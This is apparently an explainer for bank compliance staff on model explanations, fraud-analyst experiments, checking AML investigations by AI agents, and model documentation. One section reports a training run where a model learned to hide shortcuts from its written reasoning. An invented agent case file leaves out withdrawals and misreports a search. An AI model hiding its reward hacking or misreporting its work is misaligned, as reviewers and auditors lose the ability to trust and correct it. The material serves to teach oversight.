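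A real model may have hundreds of inputs, which form far too many groups to try, so SHAP tools estimate the shares or use shortcuts that work for certain kinds of model. They must also replace the missing inputs, usually with values from other customers, and the choice of customers affects the shares.

The shares can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. A reviewer who sees 0.325 beside the cash might think cash alone would have raised the score to 0.375, but the model would have given 0.20. Most of the rise, 0.35 out of 0.55, comes from the two signs appearing together, and the formula splits that part equally between them.

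More importantly, the shares explain the score, but they do not show that the customer did anything wrong. They would still add up to the score even if the model had learned meaningless patterns. A reviewer who writes "escalated because unusual cash contributed 0.325" has explained the score but given no reason to suspect the builder, who may simply pay casual workers in cash.

The other common tool, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an alert and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores and presents the weights as the explanation. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same alert can give different explanations.

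### Two experiments with fraud analysts

The experiments closest to alert review took place at an online retailer, where software approves low-risk purchases, rejects high-risk ones and leaves the doubtful ones to people. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 doubtful purchases, half of them fraudulent. For the first 200, the analysts had only the transaction data. For the next 200, they also had the model's score. For the other 900, they saw the score and the six most influential inputs according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method.

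The analysts' accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about chance level, when they saw the model's score. With explanations, it rose to between 57% and 60%, but that improvement was not statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate without the model, although they took longer.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same analysts in a more realistic setting (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022). About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and they could escalate a purchase to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases in each condition.

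The researchers also measured financial losses, counting a missed fraud as three times the purchase price and a blocked honest purchase as 0.8 times. In two extra placebo conditions, the "explanation" consisted of random inputs or obviously irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
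|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 82% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 81% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 83% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random inputs | not tested | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | not tested | 81% | 9.7% | 62 |

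(The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated purchase.)

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. The explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and placebo explanations with random inputs did about as well as real ones. The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They rated the placebos poorly, but their decisions hardly changed.

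Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% with SHAP, a result that should worry a compliance officer more than the averages do. With roughly 75 frauds in each condition, the difference is only about eight frauds and could be due to chance. But an experiment this small also can't show that explanations are harmless.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to about explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain in the earlier study as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, reported that it was not. The studies contradict each other more on the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second.

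The difference in fraud rates probably explains part of this. Approving every purchase would have been right 85% of the time in the second experiment, a higher accuracy than in any row of the table, but only half the time in the first. Analysts in the second experiment approved 72% of purchases without the score and 81% with it, and approving more purchases tends to help when few are fraudulent. Analysts used to 15% fraud may also have been too trusting when half the purchases were fraudulent.

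Both experiments relied on three people, who always saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations. In the second, SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos last, when the analysts had apparently got better at ignoring them. The extra 16 seconds for SHAP would hardly matter at the imaginary bank, where an alert takes 24 minutes. The bigger problem is that the bank would be paying for a tool that made its reviewers more confident but no more accurate.

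### What later experiments added

Later research has mostly reached similar conclusions. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, tested explanations in a simplified robo-adviser that recommends life insurance plans. The explanations did not help people understand the recommendations, or follow the good ones and reject the bad ones. More conversational explanations increased trust, sometimes to the user's detriment.

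*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial on 4,645 real savings contracts at a French robo-adviser. About half the contracts came with a chart of the factors behind the recommended level of risk. Customers who saw the chart accepted the recommendation no more often than those who didn't. The chart came directly from a transparent model, so an inaccurate chart can't explain the result. But the trial didn't measure whether customers were right to accept the advice.

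An accurate explanation doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people charts with highlights on the parts an AI had supposedly used, and asked them to predict its decisions. People predicted worse when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some did much better than chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

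The evidence from crime specialists is thinner. *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, from the Singapore bank OCBC, reports that a team of three analysts found SHAP charts slow to interpret and preferred summaries written by a language model, though the summaries sometimes exaggerated the SHAP values as much as tenfold. The study collected the analysts' feedback but did not measure whether their decisions improved. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) observed crime analysts who often checked an AI tool's suggestions with their traditional methods, which is encouraging. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment with anti-money-laundering reviewers.

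### How explanations fail

Different explanation tools can produce different reasons for the same score. In the 2021 fraud experiment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter had about three of their six displayed inputs in common, and LIME and TreeInterpreter had only one or two. A bank that changed tools could therefore give an auditor a different explanation for an old alert, even though the alert and the model had not changed.

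Explanation tools rank inputs less accurately when the inputs are correlated. Cickovic and Serafino (2026) tested this in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog. They simulated data with 50 inputs whose true importance they knew, applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods to four kinds of model, and repeated the exercise 500 times. When the inputs were independent, the methods ranked them almost perfectly. When the inputs were mildly correlated, typically at about 0.2, the agreement between the true and estimated rankings usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Some important inputs dropped out of the top ten.

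Transaction monitoring models have many overlapping inputs. OCBC's model has 280 inputs, many of which measure the same behaviour over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. If two nearly identical inputs measured the building firm's unusual cash, its share of 0.325 might split into two shares of about 0.16. The new counterparty, at 0.225, would then top the list, and a hurried reviewer might start with the wrong payments. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs, so a bank could show one combined figure for cash.

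Their test is a little unfair to the tools, because it compares the explanations with the process that generated the data. If a model relied on the wrong one of two correlated inputs, an explanation that showed this would be correct about the model. Such an explanation still wouldn't help reviewers much, since they want to know about the customer.

Explanations can also persuade people whether or not the model is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade. Reviewers also can't rely on feeling that they understand. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's ratings of the explanations matched how well they predicted the AI's decisions only when the explanations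 were fully correct, and a reviewer has no way to know whether they are.

Explanations can also be hard to read. Before OCBC added written summaries, an analyst might see "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34". This means the customer received unusually large sums in the past week compared with the past six months. The 0.34 is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so it multiplies the model's raw odds by about 1.4. Even the developers seem to have misread one of their charts. They write that low account activity pushed scores down, then conclude that inactive accounts are the stronger sign of a money mule.

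In *CoAX* (2026), people often looked only at the longest bars in a chart, and some gave up on the explanation because it confused them. In money laundering cases, the chart may have no bar for the important fact. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), which promotes a rival method, points out that SHAP divides a score among separate inputs and can't show a pattern such as one account sending money to many others. In its cryptocurrency data, the most influential inputs included the year and the day of the week, which a reviewer can't act on.

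### Reasons that a reviewer can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a reason for these disappointing results. They argue that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that people can use them to check the AI's answer. For example, if an AI says that a maze has a way out, most people would have to solve the maze to check, but if the AI also draws the path, they can simply follow it. A list of influential inputs describes how the AI reached its answer but doesn't give people a similar way to check it.

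Fok and Weld compiled results from 29 tasks. People and AI together clearly did better than either alone in only five, the same five in which the explanation let people check the AI's answer. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld developed their idea about checking to make sense of these studies and decided for themselves which explanations allowed it.

Fok and Weld also set a high bar, since an explanation might make a reviewer better without making the reviewer and model together better than the model alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation tested reliably improved people's decisions. Fok and Weld say that highlighted words in this kind of task cannot be checked. Checking may be the most dependable way for explanations to help, but probably not the only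 one.

For the building firm, a checkable reason would be "25 cash withdrawals totalling €50,000 in six months", with a link to the list. The reviewer can open it, count the withdrawals and compare them with the firm's invoices. These checks confirm the facts but don't settle whether the firm is laundering money.

Low scores are harder to check than high ones because a few odd payments can justify a high score, while no list of ordinary payments can prove that an account contains nothing suspicious. Checkable reasons should therefore help reviewers dismiss false positives more than they help them find missed cases. The bank still needs to review samples of low-scoring alerts.

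The fraud analysts asked for something similar in interviews after the second experiment. They wanted reasons they could easily verify against other data, and they wanted to know whether a reason matched their team's usual practice. One had stopped reading explanations that made no sense. But such requests are weak evidence of what works. In all three experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues, participants liked reason codes least, even where they performed better with them.

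The imaginary bank could run its own test. If each of its 16 reviewers decided the same 40 planted cases, half with checkable reasons and half without, the bank would have 640 decisions to compare. If all the cases deserved escalation, that would be roughly enough to detect an improvement from 70% caught to 80%, though possibly somewhat too few because the same people and cases recur. The bank should also include some harmless cases, since a list of alarming facts may lead reviewers to escalate everything.

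### Models simple enough to read

A bank can use a model that people can read from the start, instead of explaining a complicated one afterwards. The calculation itself is then the explanation, so there are no competing accounts of it. The Dutch banks interviewed for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) already used such models for lending. One bank's mortgage model used about ten inputs, and capital rules kept complex models out of credit risk calculations. For anti-money-laundering work, however, the banks used more varied and advanced models.

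The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. A logistic regression, a common readable model, adds up points for each input and converts the total into a probability. If it scored unusual cash alone at 0.20 and a new counterparty alone at 0.10, as in the earlier example, it would score the building firm, which has both, at about 0.35, well short of 0.60. A developer can add extra points for the combination, but must first find it among the 39,060 possible pairs of 280 inputs.

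The accuracy a bank would lose by using a readable model depends on its data, so it should build both models and compare them. Suppose the complex model can close 20,000 alerts a year with an acceptable number of missed cases, and the readable one can close only 17,000. Reviewers would have to decide another 3,000 alerts, which would take the whole team a little over nine working days. Some compliance officers would gladly accept the extra work for a model they could read.

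Compliance staff shouldn't expect reviewers to decide better because a model is readable. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which readable models had no significant advantage over explanations added afterwards. The benefit comes when someone examines the model before launch. A fraud specialist who reads the model's points table may notice that trade invoices lower the score and object. Tests against the bank's past decisions would miss that fault. This assumes a short table, since few people would read one with 280 rows.

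### Different explanations for different staff

Kuiper and colleagues asked 21 people at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities which of ten kinds of information a supervisor would need about an AI system. For anti-money-laundering systems, the supervisors wanted all ten, including the training data, the system's performance and the names of those accountable for it. One bank thought only four were relevant, and left out the reasons for a particular outcome. Another bank's answers nearly matched the supervisors'. The sample is small and five years old, but a compliance officer could still ask a supervisor about the same list before buying an explanation tool.

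Developers and validators get the most from attribution tools because they can average the results over many customers. At OCBC, the most influential input was the customer's age, and older customers tended to get higher scores. The developers suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment as money mules. A reviewer who handles one alert at a time might never spot this pattern, but a compliance officer who sees it in a chart can ask whether the bank should use age.

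Kuiper and colleagues did not interview auditors. A SHAP chart would have given the auditors at the European bank only part of what they wanted. It could explain why a closed alert scored low, but they would also need to know who set the cut-off and why, which the model's documentation should record.

At one of the Dutch banks, anti-money-laundering investigators received SHAP output with their alerts. At another, analysts saw the most relevant inputs, while separate quality assurance staff judged the quality of the model's output. That division seems sensible, because reviewers need to know which payments to examine but don't need the model's weights. Withholding the weights may also prevent abuse, since a dishonest employee who knew exactly what lowers a money laundering score could sell that knowledge. One bank kept the details of its mortgage model from the employees who used it so that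 nobody could game the system.

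## Reviewing investigations written by AI agents

An AI agent gives the reviewer a finished case file instead of a score. The file describes the customer and the payments, lists the searches the agent ran, and recommends closing or escalating the alert. It will read like a competent colleague's work even if the investigation was poor.

### From an alert to a case file

An agent's language model has a set of tools, which are programs it can run to look things up or do calculations. OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a worked example for developers, uses an invented wholesaler of home goods. In one day the firm deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 in cash, then wires $28,200 to an overseas supplier. The investigation runs as follows:

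1. The agent retrieves the customer's profile and the reason for the alert.
2. It retrieves the transactions, each with a reference number.
3. It runs a check for two patterns: several cash deposits of just under $10,000 on one day, and money that leaves soon after it arrives. The wire equals 98.9% of the cash, so the check finds both.
4. It fills in a form with a recommendation, two findings with their reference numbers and totals, the information still missing, and suggested next steps.
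5. Ordinary software recalculates the totals, and rejects the form if any are wrong or if the agent skipped a tool.
6. A qualified person approves or rejects the analysis. Only after approval can another agent draft a suspicious activity report, and neither agent can file one.

Commercial agents have more places to search. The vendor Unit21 describes one that also checks watchlists and compares the alert with the bank's policy.

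OpenAI tested the recalculation by changing the cash deposit total in one finding to $50,000 while leaving the real reference numbers in place. The software rejected the altered finding. A reviewer who only opened the references to confirm that the three deposits existed might have missed the change.

But this software checks only the two patterns its developer chose. The form has room for two findings, so an agent that found something else could report it only in the free text, which the software doesn't verify. A human reviewer can also approve carelessly, because the software requires only a reason of at least 12 characters, and "Reviewed, no concerns" would do. OpenAI offers the example as teaching material and warns that it is not a production system.

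### What vendors report

Most published statistics on AI agents in use come from the companies that sell the agents. Bretton AI's agents have completed more than 1.2 million investigations and saved over 195,000 hours of work, according to the company's profile in G2's *Bretton AI Reviews*, which lists Robinhood, Mercury and Coastal Community Bank as customers. That is about ten minutes saved per investigation, but Bretton AI's *What ‘bank-grade’ agentic AI really means* describes analysts who used to spend an hour gathering data for each alert. The average may be this low because many of the investigations were quick checks of names against lists.

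Vendors claim the most automation for this kind of name screening. Bretton advertises up to 100% automation of first-level sanctions reviews. For transaction monitoring, it claims 83% faster triage, with an analyst still making the judgement. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents resolve up to 95% of screening alerts and cut review time by 83%.

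causaLens' *98% to 1%* describes an unnamed financial firm with about 105,000 screening alerts a month and more than 50 staff to handle them. Agents closed the false positives without a person and took about five minutes per alert. The vendor reports that they missed no true matches in the first phase, which means little without the number of true matches in the test.

It is harder to learn whether a person or the agent decides the difficult cases. In February, Bretton AI (2026) launched a product for complex investigations and said people should lead them. But Bretton AI's *AI agents for financial crime compliance* advertises "Full L1 & L2 Automation", which covers the first review and the deeper investigation. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking claims of AI adoption with "a pinch of salt". A bank should ask for a list of the decisions the agent makes alone.

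Agents can also change without the bank doing anything. In a product update, Bretton AI told customers that its improved screening would automatically clear fewer alerts that needed escalation, which implies that the old version had cleared some. The upgrade applied to every screening alert, "with nothing to turn on", so a bank that had tested the agent a week earlier would have been using a version it had not tested. US guidance on model risk does not cover agents, so the bank should require in its contract advance notice of changes and time to rerun its planted cases.

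### The case for agents

An AI agent can run every search that the policy requires on every alert. It can also apply the policy consistently to similar customers, which human reviewers don't always do.

Agents are especially useful for backlogs. Starling's corrected sanctions screening, for example, produced about 48,000 alerts. At 320 alerts a day, the imaginary bank's team would need 150 working days to clear that many, and would have no time for new ones. Bretton AI's *AI-native financial crime operations* offers to clear backlogs with both agents and experienced investigators.

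The present system also sets a poor standard. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites an Interpol estimate that the industry detects only about 2% of financial crime flows, although spending rose by up to 10% a year in some countries between 2015 and 2022. Investigating alerts faster won't find customers that no rule or score flagged, but it could free staff to look for them.

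A bank should test an agent's consistency before relying on it, for instance by giving it the same alert ten times and comparing its recommendations. *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026), a benchmark of searches for bad news about businesses, measures reliability across repeated runs as well as accuracy. However, a consistent agent also repeats its mistakes. If one of the imaginary bank's reviewers misunderstands invoice fraud, the mistake affects 20 alerts a day, while the same mistake in an agent affects all 320.

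### The L1 AML Bench

Researchers have studied how to detect money laundering much more than the investigation that follows, as *Toward An Agentic Approach in Anti-Money Laundering Investigation for Typology Classification* points out. The most relevant test so far is Bretton's L1 AML Bench, described in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 3 December 2026). Bretton gave 14 models 79 first-level investigations. To pass, a model had to make the right escalation decision and write an accurate record that the bank could defend.

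Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate (43%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%). Across all the models, 65% of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and records. So 57% of the matching decisions fell short of that standard, and a bank that measured only agreement with its staff would count them as successes.

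The average pass rate fell to 13% in complex cases with ten or more counterparties (the people or firms on the other side of the payments). A bank knows the number of counterparties before it assigns an alert, so it could send these cases straight to human investigators. All 14 models failed the same 24 cases. Missing a necessary escalation is more dangerous than flagging harmless activity, and eight of the models made that mistake more often.

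These rates don't carry over directly to a bank's ordinary work, where a program that closed every alert would be right more than nine times in ten. If models matched analysts only 65% of the time, the benchmark probably contains a much higher share of cases that deserved escalation than a bank normally sees. With only 79 cases, a pass rate of 43% also has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 55%, so luck may explain part of the gap between first and fifth place.

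Some of the analysts' decisions may have been wrong, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer. Randall gives no pass rate for people on the same cases, and some human files would surely fail the standard for records too. Bretton sells investigations to banks, so it has a commercial interest in low scores for general-purpose models, which make a specialist product look necessary.

An earlier test gave similarly poor results. Cove Labs, which evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading developers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. Even the best model got one in three risk ratings wrong (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*). According to Cove Labs, the industry standard for operational use is above 90% correct (Fintech Brain Food, *The Benchmark Will Eat Finance*).

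GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are not among the five leaders that Randall names. Bretton very likely did not test these newer models, though they may have been tested and scored no better than GPT-6.1 Sol. Nobody appears to have published later results, so a bank choosing an agent now has to test the candidates on its own cases.

### Marking up a case file

Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. In the invented file below, an agent has investigated the fictional building firm and recommends closing the alert. The file includes a reviewer's notes.

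| Sentence in the case file | Evidence cited | Reviewer's note |
|---|---|---|
| "In six months the firm received €100,000 from businesses in related trades." | Incoming payments | Correct. |
| "It also received a loan of €50,000 in five parts." | Five payments | The payments are real, but the word "loan" comes only from their descriptions. Where is the contract? |
| "It withdrew €30,000 in cash, which is normal for a firm that pays casual workers." | 15 withdrawals | These 15 do add up to €30,000. The account shows 25, totalling €50,000. Nothing here shows that the firm pays casual workers. |
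| "A search found no adverse news about the lender." | Search log | The agent searched for the building firm's name, not the lender's. |
| "The activity fits the firm's business. Recommendation: close." | None | €50,000 came in as a "loan" and €50,000 went out in cash. Escalate. |

The reviewer can check the cited facts by following the links. That is enough to confirm the invoices and to discover that the search used the wrong name.

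The missing withdrawals are harder to find, because all 15 cited withdrawals exist, their total is right, and no link leads to the other ten. Omitting those ten also hides the most suspicious fact in the case, that the cash withdrawn equals the supposed loan. The reviewer has to open the whole account history to see this, preferably before reading the agent's version. Ordinary software could help by listing the payments that the file does not cite, largest first, but it could not list evidence that the bank never collected, such as the loan contract.

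An agent can also get every figure right and still draw the wrong conclusion. It might report all 25 withdrawals correctly but decide that the cash paid the workers. In the L1 AML Bench, for 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from errors of judgement rather than data. A reviewer who only checks the cited facts would probably miss most of an agent's wrong decisions. It helps to ask what evidence would exist if the innocent explanation were true. For example, a builder who pays casual workers in cash should have some record of their hours or wages.

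All this takes time. If triage became 83% faster, an alert at the imaginary bank would take about four minutes instead of 24. An experienced reviewer might check the building firm's file that quickly, but a case with a dozen counterparties would take longer, so a bank shouldn't base its targets on the vendor's figure.

### Why written reasoning is not proof

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent's file may include some of that reasoning or a summary of it. This text can leave out factors that influenced the agent's recommendation, so it might mislead reviewers who treat it as a record of how the agent reached its conclusion.

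Google found an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a good grade without doing the task properly, also affected the model's written reasoning. During training, the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

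In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore seems to have taught the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small, did not contribute to any production model, and did not involve money laundering. But even at the start, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned.

A bank could create similar pressure if it trained an agent to produce files that reviewers accept. The agent might learn to write more convincing reasons instead of investigating better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That should reduce the risk that an agent will report a search it never ran, though an honest agent can still misjudge a loan.

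People's stated reasons don't always match how they decided either. An auditor can judge a reviewer's reasons by the evidence for them, and reviewers should test an agent's reasoning the same way. To find out what the agent did, reviewers need a log of its searches, recorded by ordinary software as they happened. In the building firm's case, the log showed the wrong name, but nothing in the agent's sentence about the lender indicated a problem.

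A validator can also change the facts and run the case again. For example, if the agent attributes a builder's cash to casual workers, the validator could change the business to a software consultancy. If the recommendation stays the same, the casual workers probably had little effect on it.

### Comparing ways to check an agent

Suppose the imaginary bank gives an agent all 80,000 alerts that its reviewers now decide. Those reviewers cost about $2.6 million a year at $80 an hour, the rate Ahn and colleagues use for an analyst's time. The bank could have people check every file, have them reinvestigate a sample, or pay for a second AI agent to investigate every alert.

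Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives a rough idea of the second agent's cost. On a set of general tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task, Gemini 4 Argon cost $1.99 at a temporary discount, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $0.74. An alert could cost more or less than these tasks. The other assumptions in the table are illustrative.

| Check | Assumptions | Cost per year | What it tends to miss |
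|---|---|---|---|
| People check every file | 12 minutes each | $1.3 million | Plausible mistakes, especially if nearly all files are sound |
| People reinvestigate a random sample | 2,000 alerts at 24 minutes each | $64,000 | Nearly all individual mistakes outside the sample |
| A second agent investigates every alert | $0.74 to $3.26 each, with people settling the 10% on which the agents disagree | $0.3 to $0.5 million | Mistakes that both agents make |

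Checking every file would halve the present cost and give reviewers a chance to catch each mistake. But seeing a persuasive recommendation in every file and few serious cases would encourage automation bias. If the bank allowed only three minutes per file, the cost would fall to $320,000, but reviewers would have time to do little more than read.

Reviewing a sample is the cheapest option and the best way to estimate how often the agent is wrong, provided that the reviewers investigate without seeing the agent's file. But it corrects few of the agent's errors. If the agent wrongly closed 500 alerts, a sample of 2,000 would contain about a dozen of them, and the rest would stay closed unless the bank recognised a pattern and searched for similar cases.

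Much of the cost of a second agent is staff time, because someone has to settle the disagreements. How well it protects against errors also depends on the two agents making different mistakes, and the L1 AML Bench gives reason to doubt that they would. If the 14 models had failed independently, with an average pass rate of 28%, the chance of all of them failing a given case would be at most 0.72 to the power of 14, or about 1%. On average, fewer than one of the 79 cases would then have defeated every model, but 24 did. Doubtful answers may explain a few of these, but models from different companies evidently fail many of the same cases.

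Checking a file can be easier than investigating an alert, so a model that fails the benchmark may still detect that an agent searched for the wrong name. Ordinary software can recalculate totals more cheaply and reliably than a model can. But a second model that reads only the first agent's file and the evidence it cites cannot find the missing withdrawals. The second agent should start from the alert and the account history, as a person doing a blind second review would.

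The bank could sensibly use ordinary software to check the figures in every file, and send cases with many counterparties directly to people. A second agent could investigate the rest, and people would settle any disagreements between the two agents. People should also reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts that both agents recommended closing. Otherwise, if both agents overlooked the same ten withdrawals, nobody at the bank would look at the building firm again. The bank will still need reviewers who can investigate an alert from scratch, although agents are taking over the work that junior staff used to learn from.

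## Documents and records that let others check a decision

Two years after a reviewer closes an alert, the reviewer may have left the bank and the vendor may have replaced the model. An auditor who asks about the alert then depends on records made at the time. Some of these describe the system and apply to every alert it scores. A decision record covers a single alert and contains the evidence, the system's output, the decision and the reasons for it.

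| Document | Who writes it | Who mainly uses it | What question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | The manager who wants the system | Compliance officer, validator | Which decisions may the bank base on the score? |
| Datasheet | Developer or vendor | Validator | Where did the training data come from, and who decided the labels? |
| Model card | Developer or vendor | Compliance officer, buyers | What is the model for, and how well does it work? |
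| List of known limits | Developer and validator, with reports from reviewers | Reviewers | When should I ignore the score? |
| Validation report | Validator | Compliance officer, board, auditors | Did the model pass an independent test, and what did the test leave open? |
| Change log | Developer or vendor | Validator, auditors | Which version was running that day, and what was new in it? |
| Vendor instructions | Vendor | Technical staff, coordinators | How must the bank set up and run the system? |
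| Decision record | Software and the reviewer | Later reviewers, auditors | Why did the bank close or escalate this alert? |

Researchers led by Margaret Mitchell proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard summary of a model's uses, performance and limits. Datasheets do the same for data. Many firms put several of these documents into one file, which is fine as long as each reader can find the page they need.

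### How complete the documents are, and who reads them

Most regulatory audits of AI systems rely on documents as their main evidence, according to *PASTA* (2026), although the usual templates cover technical capabilities better than legal duties. Nobody appears to have measured the quality of the documents that vendors give banks. The largest studies of model documentation use Hugging Face, a public website where anyone can publish a model.

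More than 60% of the models had no model card, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, analysed the 450,000 cards that existed in July 2024. Only 14% mentioned risks, and in 96% of those, the passage was copied from a much smaller set of cards. Writers tend to fill in what they already know. Of the 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% covered the model's architecture and test measures, but only about 60% listed uses to avoid.

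Popular models have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found explicit sections on intended use, limits or risks in 12 of the 18 cards it examined. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked the cards of 500 models by hand and found only a weak link between a card's completeness and the model's performance, so a bank can't take a thorough card as a sign of a good model.

Hobbyists publish many of these models, whereas a bank's vendor has a contract with a paying customer, so American hospital software is a closer comparison. From January 2025, makers of certified health record software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool in the software, such as who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs. They also had to publish how they managed the tool's risks. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements*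 examined 35 developers and found their reports inconsistent and often incomplete, even though all 35 were certified.

The US government is ending both requirements on 28 December under an October 2026 rule, partly because clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports. When the federal health IT office proposed the change, it said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one of the fields. The California Department of Justice (2026) quoted that claim in a letter of objection and replied that providers it had interviewed wanted such information. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents called AI transparency important.

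Neither argument proves much, because hospitals have no reason to publish who opened a help screen, and people can call a document important without reading it. Nonalgorithmic argues more convincingly that a clinician on a night shift was never the main reader. A hospital's purchasing and safety teams needed the facts before a tool went live, and again later to compare the vendor's promises with the results. At a bank, the compliance officer and the validator have that job. The bank can also answer part of the question by having its software log whether reviewers open the card.

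### Whether documents change decisions

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 235 people, 65 of them compliance experts. Each person received a short card about one AI system and a full report about another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. Participants wrote one email for or against each system. They worked faster with the card, and two raters who didn't know which document the writer had used judged the emails written with it to be better argued.

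In the main experiment by Rao and colleagues, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two AI models. They gave better arguments and chose more cautiously with a report that ranked the risks of particular uses than with the original model card.

These experiments show that a better document can change how people argue for a decision, but they did not measure whether the decisions were right. The two research teams share members, and each tested a document it had designed. It seems that no one has published a test of whether a model card helps alert reviewers catch a wrong score. The imaginary bank could run one by giving half of its reviewers a page about the model's weaknesses, then comparing how the two halves handle planted cases.

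That page should be short. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand, although the short version made them trust the AI slightly less. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) has headings that suit this purpose, including how to use the tool, where not to use it, its known limits and whom to contact about a problem. For the bank's reviewers, four entries might be enough:

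- The score ranks alerts by how often similar ones led to escalation. It is not the probability that the customer is a criminal.
- The model uses only payments at this bank. It does not use contracts, letters or phone calls.
- The validator had too few cases of invoice fraud to test the model on them. Ignore low scores on trade invoices.
- If a score looks wrong, decide on the evidence and send the alert number to the validator.

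A validation report might contain the third entry too, but perhaps on page 60, and in words that only another validator would follow.

### A complete decision record

Suppose the fictional building firm's alert gets a low score, so the software would normally close it. The bank sends one in 50 such alerts, chosen at random, to reviewers, and this is one of them. The reviewer has to decide before seeing the score.

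| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | No. 48213, 1 July 2026. Cash withdrawals over six months passed the limit. |
| Data | All payments up to midnight on 30 June. Customer profile from March 2025. |
| Model | Version 3.2, running since 1 June 2026. |
| Score and cut-off | 0.02. Software closes alerts below 0.03. Random sample, so sent to a reviewer. |
| What the reviewer saw | 2 July, 10:04: the alert, the profile and the whole account history, but no score. |
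| Evidence checked | 25 cash withdrawals totalling €50,000. Five "loan" payments from one account, also €50,000. Invoices of €100,000. A news search on the lender, which found nothing. |
| Evidence missing | A loan contract. Any record of wages paid in cash. |
| Decision | 10:26: escalate. |
| Reasons | "The cash taken out equals the loan. Nothing on file explains who the lender is or why the firm needs so much cash. A contract and wage records would change my mind." |
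| Disagreement with the system | 10:27: score displayed. "I stand by the decision. Why does this pattern score so low?" Question sent to the validator. |
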